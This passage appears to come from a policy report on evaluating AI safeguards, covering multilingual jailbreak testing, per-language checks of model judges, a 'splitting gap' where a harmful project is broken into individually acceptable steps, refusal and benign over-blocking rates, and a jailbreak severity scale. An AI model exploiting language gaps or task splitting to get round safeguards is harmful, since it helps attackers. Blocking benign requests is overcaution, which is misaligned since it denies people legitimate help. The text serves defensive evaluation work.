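People who speak the language well should translate the requests. Lee and colleagues used native Korean speakers, barred them from using AI tools, and had prompts with local references translated back into English as a check. Other reviewers then confirmed that the meaning and intent had not changed. This takes more effort than machine translation, but it should catch the kind of mistranslation that native speakers found in MultiJail.

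People also need to check the grades in each language, as the government institutes' joint exercises showed. Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 panels of three model judges with human graders, using a score that falls when a panel misses harmful content or flags harmless content. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 out of 1 there, but 0.75 on prompts written in Korean with a Korean setting. A developer who chose a judge on English results alone would have overestimated its reliability in Korean.

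To test the splitting gap, developers need harmful projects in which each step is acceptable on its own, along with legitimate projects made of similar steps. They should run these with every safeguard switched on, including account monitoring, and record whether the system intervened before the harm was complete. OpenAI already tests Astra against simulated attackers who adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. A model could pass this demanding jailbreak test and still help with a harmful project whose steps need no jailbreak. Running some of the projects in other languages would show whether the language and splitting gaps make each other worse.

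Safeguard tests should report results for harmful and harmless requests together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, did this when it tested OpenAI's safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. It also blocked 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

Anthropic and Google already test safety in several languages, so they could start by publishing a rate for each language instead of one combined figure. They would also need to repeat the tests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test on harmless academic questions, notes that a company can change a classifier without changing the model, so a measured rate applies only to the date of the test.

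Developers and governments also need a common way to describe how serious a failure is. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A large gap between languages would probably rate highly on the number of tasks and the ease of discovery, since anyone who speaks the weaker language might come across it. The scale fits split-up tasks less well, because if the rules allow every answer in a harmful project, the attacker has not needed a jailbreak and there may be nothing to rate.
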